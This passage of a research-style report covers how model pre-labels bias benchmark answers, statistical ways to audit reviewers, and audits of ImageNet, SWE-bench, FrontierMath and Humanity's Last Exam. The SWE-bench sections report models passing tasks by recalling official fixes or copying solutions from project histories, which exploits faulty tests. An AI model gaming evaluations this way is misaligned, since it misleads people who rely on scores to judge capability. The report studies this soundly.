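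A sample of 300 is usually too small to compare individual reviewers. If ten reviewers share the work, each has about 30 questions in the sample, and A is wrong on six of them. A reviewer who approved two of the six could have a true undercorrection rate anywhere between 4% and 78%. Comparing kinds of error is easier because the team can pool all the reviewers. About 60 of the 300 questions have a wrong pre-label. If four fifths of those errors are slips, the team has 48 cases for measuring how often reviewers miss slips and 12 for errors of rule. The estimate for errors of rule, which reviewers miss most often, is therefore still very rough. The team can plant errors to get more cases.

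The same 300 blind labels can also serve for the shared-error test, which shows whether the wrong answers favour A.

### Measuring the auditors

The team can test an auditor on questions whose right answers it already knows. Guo did this with the annotator who checked images from sketches and other sources in ImageNet-Hard, another set of difficult images. The annotator saw each image with its published label but no model output, and judged 41% of the labels to be wrong. On control images whose correct labels were known, the same annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and never rejected a right one. If the annotator also caught only 10 of every 14 wrong labels in the benchmark, the true share of wrong labels was 57%.

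The interval around this corrected figure runs from 40% to 90%, largely because 14 wrong labels are too few to measure the annotator's miss rate well. Another 50 or 100 controls would have been more useful than more images with unknown labels.

Auditors can also reject right answers. If *d* is the share of wrong labels that an auditor catches, *f* the share of right labels that the auditor rejects, and *r* the share of all labels that the auditor calls wrong, then the true error rate is

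*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

An auditor with a *d* of 70% and an *f* of 2% would call about 77 of the 1,000 invented answers wrong. This is close to the true 84, but only because 18 false alarms partly offset 25 missed errors. The formula gives (7.7 − 2) / (70 − 2), or 8.4%.

The control questions have to resemble the benchmark. Guo also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as a pair of judges, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On ImageNet images that many classifiers got wrong, this rule caught 68% of the wrong labels. It caught 47% on a random sample of ImageNet images, and on ImageNet-A it caught only one of the 14 that the human annotator had found. A team that assumed the 68% rate also held for ImageNet-A would have badly underestimated the number of wrong labels there.

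Using a model as the auditor may not save much human work, because people still have to measure the model's error rates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues compared using a model judge with having people check answers directly. Even under favourable assumptions, the model judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. On the image benchmark, GPT-5.5 approved 40% of the wrong answers it judged.

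People can check a sample of an automatic auditor's decisions, but some uncertainty remains. For *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, two annotators confirmed 46 of 50 such decisions, or 92%, with an interval of 81% to 97%. Of the other four decisions, two were mistakes, and there was not enough evidence to judge the other two.

### Planted errors

Planted errors are most useful while the review is still going on, when the team can retrain reviewers or change the instructions.

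The most realistic plants are mistakes that A has made. The random sample of 300 questions contains about 60 of them, and people have established the right answer to each question. The auditor can put A's wrong answers into the queues of reviewers who have not seen those questions. If the auditor needs more plants, they can alter right answers to imitate A's mistakes, for example by using the wrong year's revenue as the denominator.

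If reviewers miss 30% of 100 planted errors, the standard error of the miss rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The table shows the precision for other numbers of planted errors.

| Planted errors | Standard error | Likely range for a measured rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 points | 12–48% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 21–39% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 26–34% |

Estimating each reviewer's miss rate separately takes far more planted errors. Twenty per reviewer are enough to distinguish a strict reviewer who misses 10% from a lenient one who misses 60%, but distinguishing 25% from 35% takes about 325 per reviewer. The auditor can avoid making new planted errors by showing the same ones to several reviewers. The combined result is then less precise than the number of decisions suggests, because reviewers often miss the same errors.

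Planting errors that are easy to catch makes reviewers look better than they are. In the mix of errors used earlier, reviewers miss 20% of A's 160 slips and 69% of its 40 errors of rule. If the auditor plants only slips, the team will conclude that reviewers approved 40 of A's 200 errors, when the real number is 60. If the auditor plants equal numbers of both kinds, the team will overestimate the number at about 89. The auditor can avoid both mistakes by measuring the miss rate for each kind separately and weighting it by how common that kind is among A's real errors, which the random sample shows.

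Plants can also change how reviewers work. Adding 100 of them to the 1,000 questions raises the share of wrong answers in the queue from 20% to 27%, and reviewers who find more errors may become more watchful. If the plants have an unusual format or all arrive on the same day, reviewers may recognise them and check only those carefully. It is fair to tell reviewers in advance that the queue contains test items without identifying them.

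The auditor should also include answers known to be right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. If reviewers change 3% of 100 such answers, the standard error of that rate is 1.7 percentage points.

The team also needs a list of every planted error, stored separately from the labels, so that it can remove them all before publication. Any planted error that a reviewer approved and the team forgot to remove would become a wrong reference answer.

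### Estimating the errors that two auditors both missed

When two auditors work independently, the overlap between their findings provides an estimate of how many errors neither found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two auditors each check the whole invented benchmark. One finds 50 wrong answers, the other finds 42, and 25 are on both lists. The second auditor found 25 of the first auditor's 50 errors, or half. If the second auditor also found half of all the errors, there must be 84 in total. In general, if the auditors find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors and *m* are on both lists,

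estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 50 × 42 / 25 = 84

Together they found 67 different errors, so about 17 remain. The standard error of the total is about 7.

The method assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, or at least that the errors one auditor finds are no easier than the rest for the other to find. This is rarely true. Suppose half of the 84 errors are easy and each auditor finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each auditor finds 20%. Each auditor then finds about 46 errors, and about 36 are on both lists. The estimated total falls to about 60. The auditors have found 57 different errors and believe only three are left, when 27 are.

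*Right or Wrong?*, an article on checking the numbers in statistical reports, describes an alternative by the statistician Anne Chao that allows for some errors being harder to find than others. It adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of distinct errors found, where *f*₁ is the number that only one person found and *f*₂ the number that both found. In the article's example, two people find 15 and 18 wrong numbers, including 6 in common. The simple method gives an estimated total of 45, and Chao's gives 64. Both estimates have wide intervals, 32 to 72 for the simple method and 39 to 139 for Chao's.

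In the invented example, Chao's formula raises the estimate only from 60 to 63, still far below 84, because two auditors who rarely find the hard errors provide almost no evidence that those errors exist. It is safer to treat both estimates as minimums.

An overlap calculation can't count errors that both auditors are bound to make. A similar problem arises in drug trials, where two programmers often write the same analysis independently and compare the results. In *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation for Analysis Results*, Zheng calculates how often both will go wrong at the same step. If each makes unrelated mistakes at 2% of the steps, both will go wrong at about 0.04% of them. But Zheng adds that most of the errors this check misses in practice come from shared methods and conventions based on the study's documents. If a benchmark's guidelines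 require dividing by the new year's revenue, two auditors who follow them will both accept 16.7%.

Auditors who have seen A's answers are likely to miss the same errors. Their lists will then overlap more than those of independent auditors, and the estimated number of errors will be too low. Capture–recapture is therefore useful only if neither auditor sees the pre-labels, the published answers or the other's findings.

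### When an audit finds no errors

A benchmark can contain errors even if a sample of it has none. If 3% of all answers were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. The usual shortcut for bounding the error rate is the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit at about 3/*n* after zero errors in *n* items.

This limit assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 70% of errors, the limit rises from 3% to 4.3% (3%/0.7). To show that at most 1% of answers are wrong, a perfect auditor would need to check about 300 answers without finding an error, and this auditor would need to check about 430.

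The auditor's catch rate is uncertain. If the 70% comes from 100 planted errors, the true rate could be as low as 61%, which would raise the limit after 100 clean checks to 4.9%.

In the CyberGym review, Ding and Wu found no errors in 40 tasks that the model had labelled as consistent. They report an upper limit of 7.5% on the error rate and note that it leaves out mistakes by the people who did the checking. At that limit, about 85 of the 1,134 tasks labelled consistent would be mislabelled, equal to a quarter of the 338 inconsistencies in the whole audit. Their result does not suggest that there are so many, but a sample of 40 is too small to rule it out.

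### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Statisticians can also estimate how accurate labellers are without knowing any of the right answers. These latent-class methods treat the right answer as hidden and infer it from the pattern of agreement among several people.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, usually the majority's. It estimates each person's error rates by comparing their labels with these answers, then updates the answers, giving more weight to the people who seem more reliable. These two steps repeat until the results stop changing.

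Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect medical tests by applying both to two groups of patients with different rates of disease. Each group provides three independent figures: the share of patients who are positive on both tests, only the first, and only the second. That gives six figures for six unknowns, which are the rate of disease in each group and two error rates for each test.

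In a benchmark, the "disease" would be a wrong pre-label, the "tests" would be two reviewers, and the groups might be two topics on which A's accuracy differs. Hui and Walter's method would require each reviewer to miss the same share of errors in both topics. This is doubtful, because the topic that is harder for A may also contain more errors that people find hard to notice.

Both methods also assume that, among items with the same correct answer, reviewers make mistakes independently. If one reviewer misses an error, another should be no more likely to miss it. A shared pre-label breaks this assumption because every reviewer sees the same plausible mistake.

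Suppose 40 of A's 200 errors are so convincing that every reviewer approves them, and each reviewer misses 12.5% of the other 160 at random. Each reviewer then approves 60 wrong answers, an undercorrection rate of 30%. But the statistical model can't distinguish the 40 convincing errors from right answers that everyone approved. It would estimate A's accuracy at 84% and the reviewers' undercorrection rate at only 12.5%. The model would fit the data almost perfectly, so the team would see no sign that these estimates were wrong. More reviewers wouldn't help, because they would approve the same 40 answers.

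The problem gets worse if the team counts A as a labeller. If A proposes 16.7% and two reviewers approve it, the method records three labellers agreeing, although perhaps only A worked out the answer. A fourth labeller who answers 20% without seeing A's label will look unreliable.

Latent-class methods are safer when people label from scratch, although hard questions can still lead different people to make the same mistakes. Including some questions with known answers shows whether the estimated error rates are realistic. Some versions allow for correlated mistakes, but they need either more data or a further assumption about how strong the correlation is.

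### Where the checking can stop

Each further level of auditing usually changes the estimate less than the one before, so auditing the reviewers need not lead to an endless series of audits.

Suppose an auditor who never rejects a right answer finds 59 wrong answers in the invented benchmark. In a test with 100 planted errors, the auditor catches 70, which raises the estimate of wrong answers to 84. With a test of that size, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 61% to 79%, and the estimate from about 74 to 96. If two of the planted errors the auditor accepted turn out to be right answers, the catch rate becomes 71% and the estimate drops to 82. A larger sample would then improve the estimate more than another level of checking.

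This works only if the people at each level make different mistakes. Three things help to ensure that.

**Random selection** prevents anyone from choosing the items. Ding and Wu sorted the tasks by identification number and published the seed for their random draw, so others can confirm that nobody picked the easy ones.

Even when working separately, an auditor who learned the task from the reviewers or uses the same chatbot is likely to repeat their errors. The audit is more independent if the auditor works from the original sources and has a different background from the reviewers.

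**Repeat measurement** shows how much of a disagreement is noise. The team can give the auditor 50 of the same questions again a few weeks later, much as Statistics Sweden did with its experts. But the auditor can make the same mistake twice, so consistent answers aren't necessarily right.

If all the reviewers share a mistake, only evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement will reveal it. Some answers can be tested with a proof, a program or a measurement. In CyberGym, an agent submits a file meant to trigger a known flaw in a program. The file passes if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, so no reviewer has to decide whether the crash happened.

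Even such a test can measure something slightly different from what the benchmark intends. In one run of the model GLM-5.3, 1,286 of the 1,507 submissions (85.3%) passed. Ding and Wu concluded that 89 of these had triggered a different flaw from the intended one, and that another 10 gave too little evidence to tell. Excluding these 99 lowers the pass rate to 78.8%. In one of the 89 cases, a file meant to trigger a fault in how a program reads a particular font table crashed another part of the program. It passed because the repaired version happened to fix that fault too. The 89 verdicts come mostly from a language model and have not been independently checked, so the exact number is uncertain.

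Running a program is a better way to prove that it has a fault than to prove that it has none left. For one CyberGym task, Ding and Wu built a file that still crashed the supposedly repaired program, which proved that the flaw was still there. Failing to build such a file would not have proved that the flaw was gone.

Similarly, a program can confirm that each step of a formal mathematical proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. For the revenue question, a calculator can confirm that 10 million is 20% of 50 million and 16.7% of 60 million. The benchmark should accept the percentage that fits the definition of growth, which the auditor has to look up in a source that neither A nor the reviewers wrote.

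## What audits of published benchmarks have found

Audits of well-known benchmarks have found many errors that human reviewers let through, but few can show whether pre-labels caused them. For some benchmarks, people wrote the answers without model suggestions. For others, models proposed or checked the labels, but nobody compared the results with labels that people made alone.

### ImageNet's original and revised labels

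Researchers compare image classifiers on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images in 1,000 categories. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes how the original annotators saw an image with one proposed label and only had to answer yes or no. The proposed label came from a web search for the category's name, not from a model, but the annotators were in much the same position as people who review pre-labels. They could approve the label "desk" for a photo of a desk with a computer on it, even if another category fitted better.

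The researchers took ten random images from each category and had annotators choose a label for every object from a short list, because untrained people could not have searched all 1,000 categories. This sampling means the results describe the whole validation set. However, a short list can leave out the right label.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues published new labels for the ImageNet validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They used models to select the images that needed a human check. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the team kept the original label where six models all agreed with it, and five people reviewed each of the remaining images.

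Recent classifiers had improved much less on the new labels than on the original ones. Some of the apparent progress probably came from learning the quirks of ImageNet's labelling. The original labels were also no longer the best predictor of the new ones, because some models matched people's choices better.

The new labels depend on the six models instead of the old annotators, so a wrong label stays if all six models repeat it. This could easily happen, because the same procedure produced ImageNet's training and validation labels, and a model can learn a systematic mistake from the training set and repeat it on the validation set. A newer model that avoids the mistake is then marked wrong on both versions of the benchmark.

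*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* also reports that a model's predictions matched about 90% of the training set labels. Nobody looked at the images, so the figure only measures agreement with a model that had learned from labels of the same kind. For the validation set, the article gives an estimate that about 20% of labels are wrong, compared with 11.1% and 15.7% according to the two sets of new labels that Guo used.

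The latest attempt is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which criticises earlier projects for keeping ImageNet's faulty list of categories, some of which overlap. Its researchers acknowledge that model predictions "may nudge labelling decisions", and that their annotators all had a European background and were not experts on categories that are hard to tell apart. This warns users about pre-label bias but does not quantify it. The paper also finds that ImageNet's annotation errors carry over into test sets derived from ImageNet, so a biased label can affect several benchmarks.

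### Document-parsing benchmarks

A document parser turns a page from a PDF or a scan into structured text. It has to find each block, transcribe it, reproduce tables and formulas in a markup language, and put everything in reading order. Labelling a page by hand can take a long time, so benchmark teams usually start with a model's output.

In *OmniDocBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, GPT-4o wrote the first version of the table labels, annotators corrected it with table-editing tools, and experts inspected the result. Four later benchmarks use similar methods: *MDPBench* (2026), which covers many languages; *ParseBench* (2026), which has about 2,000 pages of business documents; *Dr. DocBench* (2026), which concentrates on difficult pages such as those with chemical structures or sheet music; and FinDocBench, a set of financial documents that *LingDT-VL-OCR* (2026) introduces together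 with a parser.

| Benchmark | Source of the first draft | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| *OmniDocBench* | LayoutLMv3 for layout, PaddleOCR for text, UniMERNet for formulas, GPT-4o for tables | Annotators correct, experts inspect |
| *MDPBench* | The most typical of three models' outputs | Annotators correct, another reviewer passes or returns the page |
| FinDocBench | Several commercial and open models | Annotators correct, financial analysts refine the reading order |
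| *ParseBench* | Claude Opus for tables, Gemini 3.0 Flash for text | Annotators check tables, and approve or reject a model's suggested changes to the text |
| *Dr. DocBench* | Partial labels from a parser | Annotators correct and complete, specialists review, most pages get two annotators |

These checks may remove most of the errors. But none of the procedures, as the papers describe them, includes pages that people transcribed from scratch, so they provide no way to measure how much the first drafts affect scores such as GPT-4o's on the tables in *OmniDocBench*.

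*MDPBench* chooses as its first draft, or pre-label, the model transcription that is most similar on average to the others. Suppose models P, Q and R transcribe the same paragraph. P's and Q's versions are 90% similar, Q's and R's are 80% similar, and P's and R's are 70% similar. Q has the highest average similarity (85%), so its version becomes the pre-label. Like a majority vote, this method tends to remove mistakes that only one model makes but keep those that two models share.

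For the text in *ParseBench*, one model transcribes the page, then a second model pass compares the transcript with the original and suggests changes. A person reads the transcript and approves or rejects each change, and the cycle repeats if the text has changed. The suggestions help reviewers find errors, but they also draw attention to the passages they mark. If both passes miss an error, the reviewer has to find it unaided.

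FinDocBench's annotators concentrated on headings, reading order and tables that continue across pages, because current models still struggle with these. That was a sensible use of their time, but ordinary text may have received less scrutiny. For *Dr. DocBench*, an adjudicator settled disagreements between the two annotators but would not see a parser mistake that both had left in place.

The labels of *OmniDocBench* have changed since its release. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) uses versions 1.0, 1.5 and 1.6, and notes that they differ in their annotations and in the documents they cover, so scores are comparable only within a version. The revisions suggest that the original checks missed problems, but do not show which models the old labels favoured. An outsider could test this by checking whether the labels' HTML for long tables matches GPT-4o's output much more closely than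 any other model's, the method Goyal and colleagues used for translations.

### Model verifiers in SAM 3

*SAM 3* also introduces SA-Co, a collection of datasets for testing whether a model can outline every object that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". Its labelling system includes two kinds of model verifier, both trained on earlier human decisions. One checks whether an outline is good enough, and the other checks whether every matching object has an outline.

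The team reports that the verifiers did as well as people or better on jobs that several annotators had reviewed. This supports using them to save time, but it is weaker evidence that the outlines are right, because the reference answers came from people who had also judged an outline already on the screen. If most of those people accept outlines that are slightly too loose, accepting such an outline counts as correct, and a verifier trained on similar decisions will accept it too.

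SAM 3 performs better on the outlining task when the verifiers check its output, so they must catch some of its mistakes. As the models improve, the team plans to let them label more data without human help, so that people work only on the cases where SAM 3 fails. This makes good use of scarce labour, but if SAM 3 misses a cat and the verifier marks the image as complete, no person will check the image.

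### Few benchmarks test for pre-label bias

At least nine datasets from 2026 use models to propose or check labels: the four new document-parsing benchmarks, the latest ImageNet labels, nuReasoning, iWorld-Bench, WhoSaidIt and VERA-Hand. Only VERA-Hand seems to report a test for pre-label bias. It compares scores with and without the hands whose labels almost coincide with a program's output. These nine datasets are a small, non-random sample, so other benchmarks may well include such a test.

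*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* tested well-known benchmarks for this bias. The test needed only a small set of labels made without model proposals, so cost alone doesn't explain why such tests are rare.

### SWE-bench Verified

People wrote the questions and answers for the remaining benchmarks, so pre-labels can't explain the errors unless some of the writers used a chatbot without disclosing it. The audits show how much experts can miss even when no model has suggested an answer.

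SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects, and the reference answer for each task is a set of tests from the project. The model sees the problem description and the code, but not the tests, and it succeeds only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

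In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review, which covered 138 of the 500 tasks (27.6%). OpenAI's model o3 had not solved these tasks consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

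| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** |

For example, the tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, the description covers one bug in a mathematics program, but the tests also check fixes for two others.

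The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. This is a minimum, because nobody re-examined the other 362. Tasks that o3 solves reliably are less likely to have overly strict tests, but their tests may be so lenient that wrong solutions pass. The audit also had no comparison group of tasks that o3 could solve, so it doesn't show how often the same engineers would find fault with a sound task. Even so, three independent reviews per task had clearly not been enough. A reviewer reading a task can easily overlook that its tests require a particular function name, whereas failed attempts reveal this.

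Faulty tests favour models trained on the official solution. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2, its own model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 through such knowledge, it gained 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months. A model that has memorised an answer key benefits from errors in the key much as a pre-labelling model does, even though no reviewer saw the model's output.

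OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which its own models compete, and chose the tasks to audit based on its own model's failures. Another company's model would have failed on a somewhat different set. The article gives no scores without the faulty tasks, so it is unclear whether they affected the ranking. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

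### SWE-Bench Pro

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. The best models' solve rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed them. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers judged each task.

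| | Agents and a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks whose main fault is lenient tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers judged each task from its description, tests and official solution before they saw the automatic analysis, which should have reduced anchoring. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and OpenAI doesn't mention including sound tasks to measure how often the engineers wrongly called a task broken.

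The percentages for all 731 tasks are calculated as if the 445 unflagged tasks were sound, although neither group reviewed them. If one in ten of these were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. OpenAI's estimate of 30% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless the engineers were much too strict.

Engineers identified lenient tests as the main problem more than twice as often as the AI agents did. Lenient tests raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass, while overly strict tests lower them. A team that removes only the faults agents report may therefore correct more of the errors that lower scores than of those that raise them.

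The best model's score of 80.3% is also hard to reconcile with so many broken tasks. It corresponds to 587 solved tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so the model also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed what the tests required or already known the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

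OpenAI also does not report how models rank on the sound tasks. That ranking would be useful because models that copy solutions or exploit lenient tests might fall behind models that don't.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days, so thoroughly checking an answer may take just as long.

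On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of these flags were valid but wanted people to review them before it published new scores. A month later, it released the corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
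|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| **All** | **350** | **135** | **12** | **42%** |

The final share is higher than the first estimate. Human reviewers may have found errors that the AI had missed, or Epoch may have also counted less serious ones. Epoch does not report in either of its two notices how many of the problems passed by the AI were then rechecked by people. If people rechecked few of them, the new version could still contain errors that the AI and the problem's writer both made.

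The hardest problems did not have a higher error rate than the others, although they are presumably harder to check. Epoch removed 14% of the hardest problems, compared with under 2% of the others. If every error had made the reference answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the original benchmark. The real maximum was probably higher, because some corrections may have changed only the wording.

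Epoch reviewed all of FrontierMath, while OpenAI reviewed just over a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 42% for FrontierMath and the 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with known faults therefore don't show that FrontierMath was less accurate.

According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a digital agency's article about the update, scores rose for all models while the ranking stayed broadly the same. This is consistent with errors that were unrelated to any model's answers. But the article is a second-hand summary, and models with similar scores may still have changed places.

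Unlike OpenAI, Epoch does not compete on its own benchmark. But OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models may have an advantage that correcting the answers would not remove.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduces Humanity's Last Exam, whose 2,500 public questions came from nearly 1,000 experts. Contributors wrote an answer and an explanation for each question. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

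Several leading models had to answer a question incorrectly before it could go to review for Humanity's Last Exam. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that passed this filter. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on each question, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. As with other difficulty filters, a question was more likely to pass if its reference answer was wrong, and the reviewers were unlikely to remove all such questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

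In 2025, FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), an agent called Crow and outside experts checked the answers to 321 questions against the scientific literature. Published papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

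One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A question writer could still defend the answer on a narrow reading of the question, so the dispute is partly about what counts as an error.

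Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions itself and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one expert's objection were enough to count an answer as disputed. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's result may therefore come from the rule for combining opinions. Scale AI had a reason to prefer a stricter rule because its benchmark was under criticism, while FutureHouse had used its own agent to look for errors. Both reviews still leave a substantial share of the answers in doubt.

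FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked. If FutureHouse kept questions partly because Crow supported the reference answer, Crow and similar agents would have an advantage on this set.

*HLE-Verified* covers all 2,500 public items of Humanity's Last Exam, in all subjects. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted the question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. This second group accepted 668 items unchanged. For another 1,143, two separate teams proposed repairs, models could suggest more, and experts chose the final version. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

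Fewer than 73% of the benchmark's items may have been faulty, because the project also repaired explanations, which do not affect a model's score, and some uncertain items may have been correct. The proportions of wrong and uncertain answers vary by subject. Among items not accepted at first, reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers to be wrong, while in physics, engineering and the humanities they could not decide on about two thirds to three quarters of the answers.

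Some repairs are also debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having another model draft text that the first one accepts or rejects. Test-takers had to say how often the first model should accept the draft if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computers round numbers differently when drafting text and when checking it. The revised answer is always, which is right in theory, but an engineer could reasonably prefer the original.

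*HLE-Verified* is one of the few audits that show how corrections affect a ranking. The table gives the percentage of text-only questions that each model answered correctly. The last two columns cover only items where the question or the answer had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
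| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The revision breaks one tie but otherwise leaves the models in the same order on the whole benchmark. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 moves from third place to first. Judging by the scores, roughly 560 questions changed, so its final lead of 2.3 points on them could easily be due to chance. Its gain is more striking, at 8 points more than the gains of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Some gains quoted in the paper's text differ from this table by up to a point.

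GPT-5.2 may have been right more often where the original answer was wrong. But some revised answers may have started as a model's proposals, which would favour similar models. Independent answers to a random sample of the changed questions would help separate these explanations.

Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original answer on 20% of these questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched it on 8%. Some of these matches are legitimate because only the wording of the question was faulty. Others may be wrong answers that a model had memorised or reached by making the same mistake as the question's writer.

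The auditors work for Alibaba, and several belong to the team that develops the Qwen models. The revision raised Qwen3-Max's score on the whole benchmark by 8.2 points and the other models' scores by between 7.8 and 11.5, so there is no sign that it favoured Qwen3-Max.

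## Correcting the scores and reporting what was checked

A team that knows how often its reviewers approved wrong pre-labels and overturned right ones can estimate model A's score on correct reference answers. For any other model, the team needs new labels for a random sample of the questions. Both methods leave a margin of error, so to rank closely matched models, the team may have to correct the labels themselves.

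### The pre-labelling model's score

Solving the earlier formula for A's true accuracy *a* gives

*a* = (*m* − *u*) / (1 − *o* − *u*)

where *m* is A's measured score, *u* the undercorrection rate and *o* the overcorrection rate. In the invented benchmark this is (0.836 − 0.3) / 0.67, or 80%. The result depends heavily on the two rates:

| Undercorrection rate | Overcorrection rate | A's corrected score |
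|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 82.6% |
| 30% | 3% | 80.0% |
| 40% | 3% | 76.5% |
| 30% | 1% | 77.7% |
| 30% | 5% | 82.5% |

A two-point error in the overcorrection rate distorts the corrected score almost as much as a ten-point error in the undercorrection rate, because A gets four times as many questions right as wrong.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues derive the same correction for a related problem, in which people judge a model's answers and are sometimes wrong. The share of right answers that their judges accept corresponds to 1 − *o*, and the share of wrong answers they accept corresponds to *u*. The paper also gives the variance of the corrected score, which comes partly from judging only a sample of answers and partly from uncertainty about the judges' error rates. The second part remains however many answers they judge. The researchers did not test the correction on real human errors.

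A's measured score covers all 1,000 questions, so only the uncertainty in the two rates matters here. If the team estimated them from 100 planted errors and 100 answers known to be right, the corrected score has a standard error of 2.5 points, and A's true accuracy is probably between 75% and 85%. With 200 test items, the standard error would be smallest with about 80 planted errors and 120 right answers, and would rise to 4.2 points with 175 planted errors and 25 right answers.

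The correction also becomes less stable as reviewers get worse. At an undercorrection rate of 69%, the denominator falls from 0.67 to 0.28, so the same error in either rate changes the result more than twice as much.

The correction, like the formula it comes from, fails if A's answers change between labelling and testing, so it would not work for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the driving benchmark.

The correction also works only for A. If the team applied A's rates to B's score of 76.4%, it would get 69.3%, although B is right on 80% of the questions. A's lead would grow from 7.2 to 10.7 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure when one model judged the answers of two others. On a set of biology questions, the judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, but did much better with Qwen 2.5's. Using one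 set of error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.
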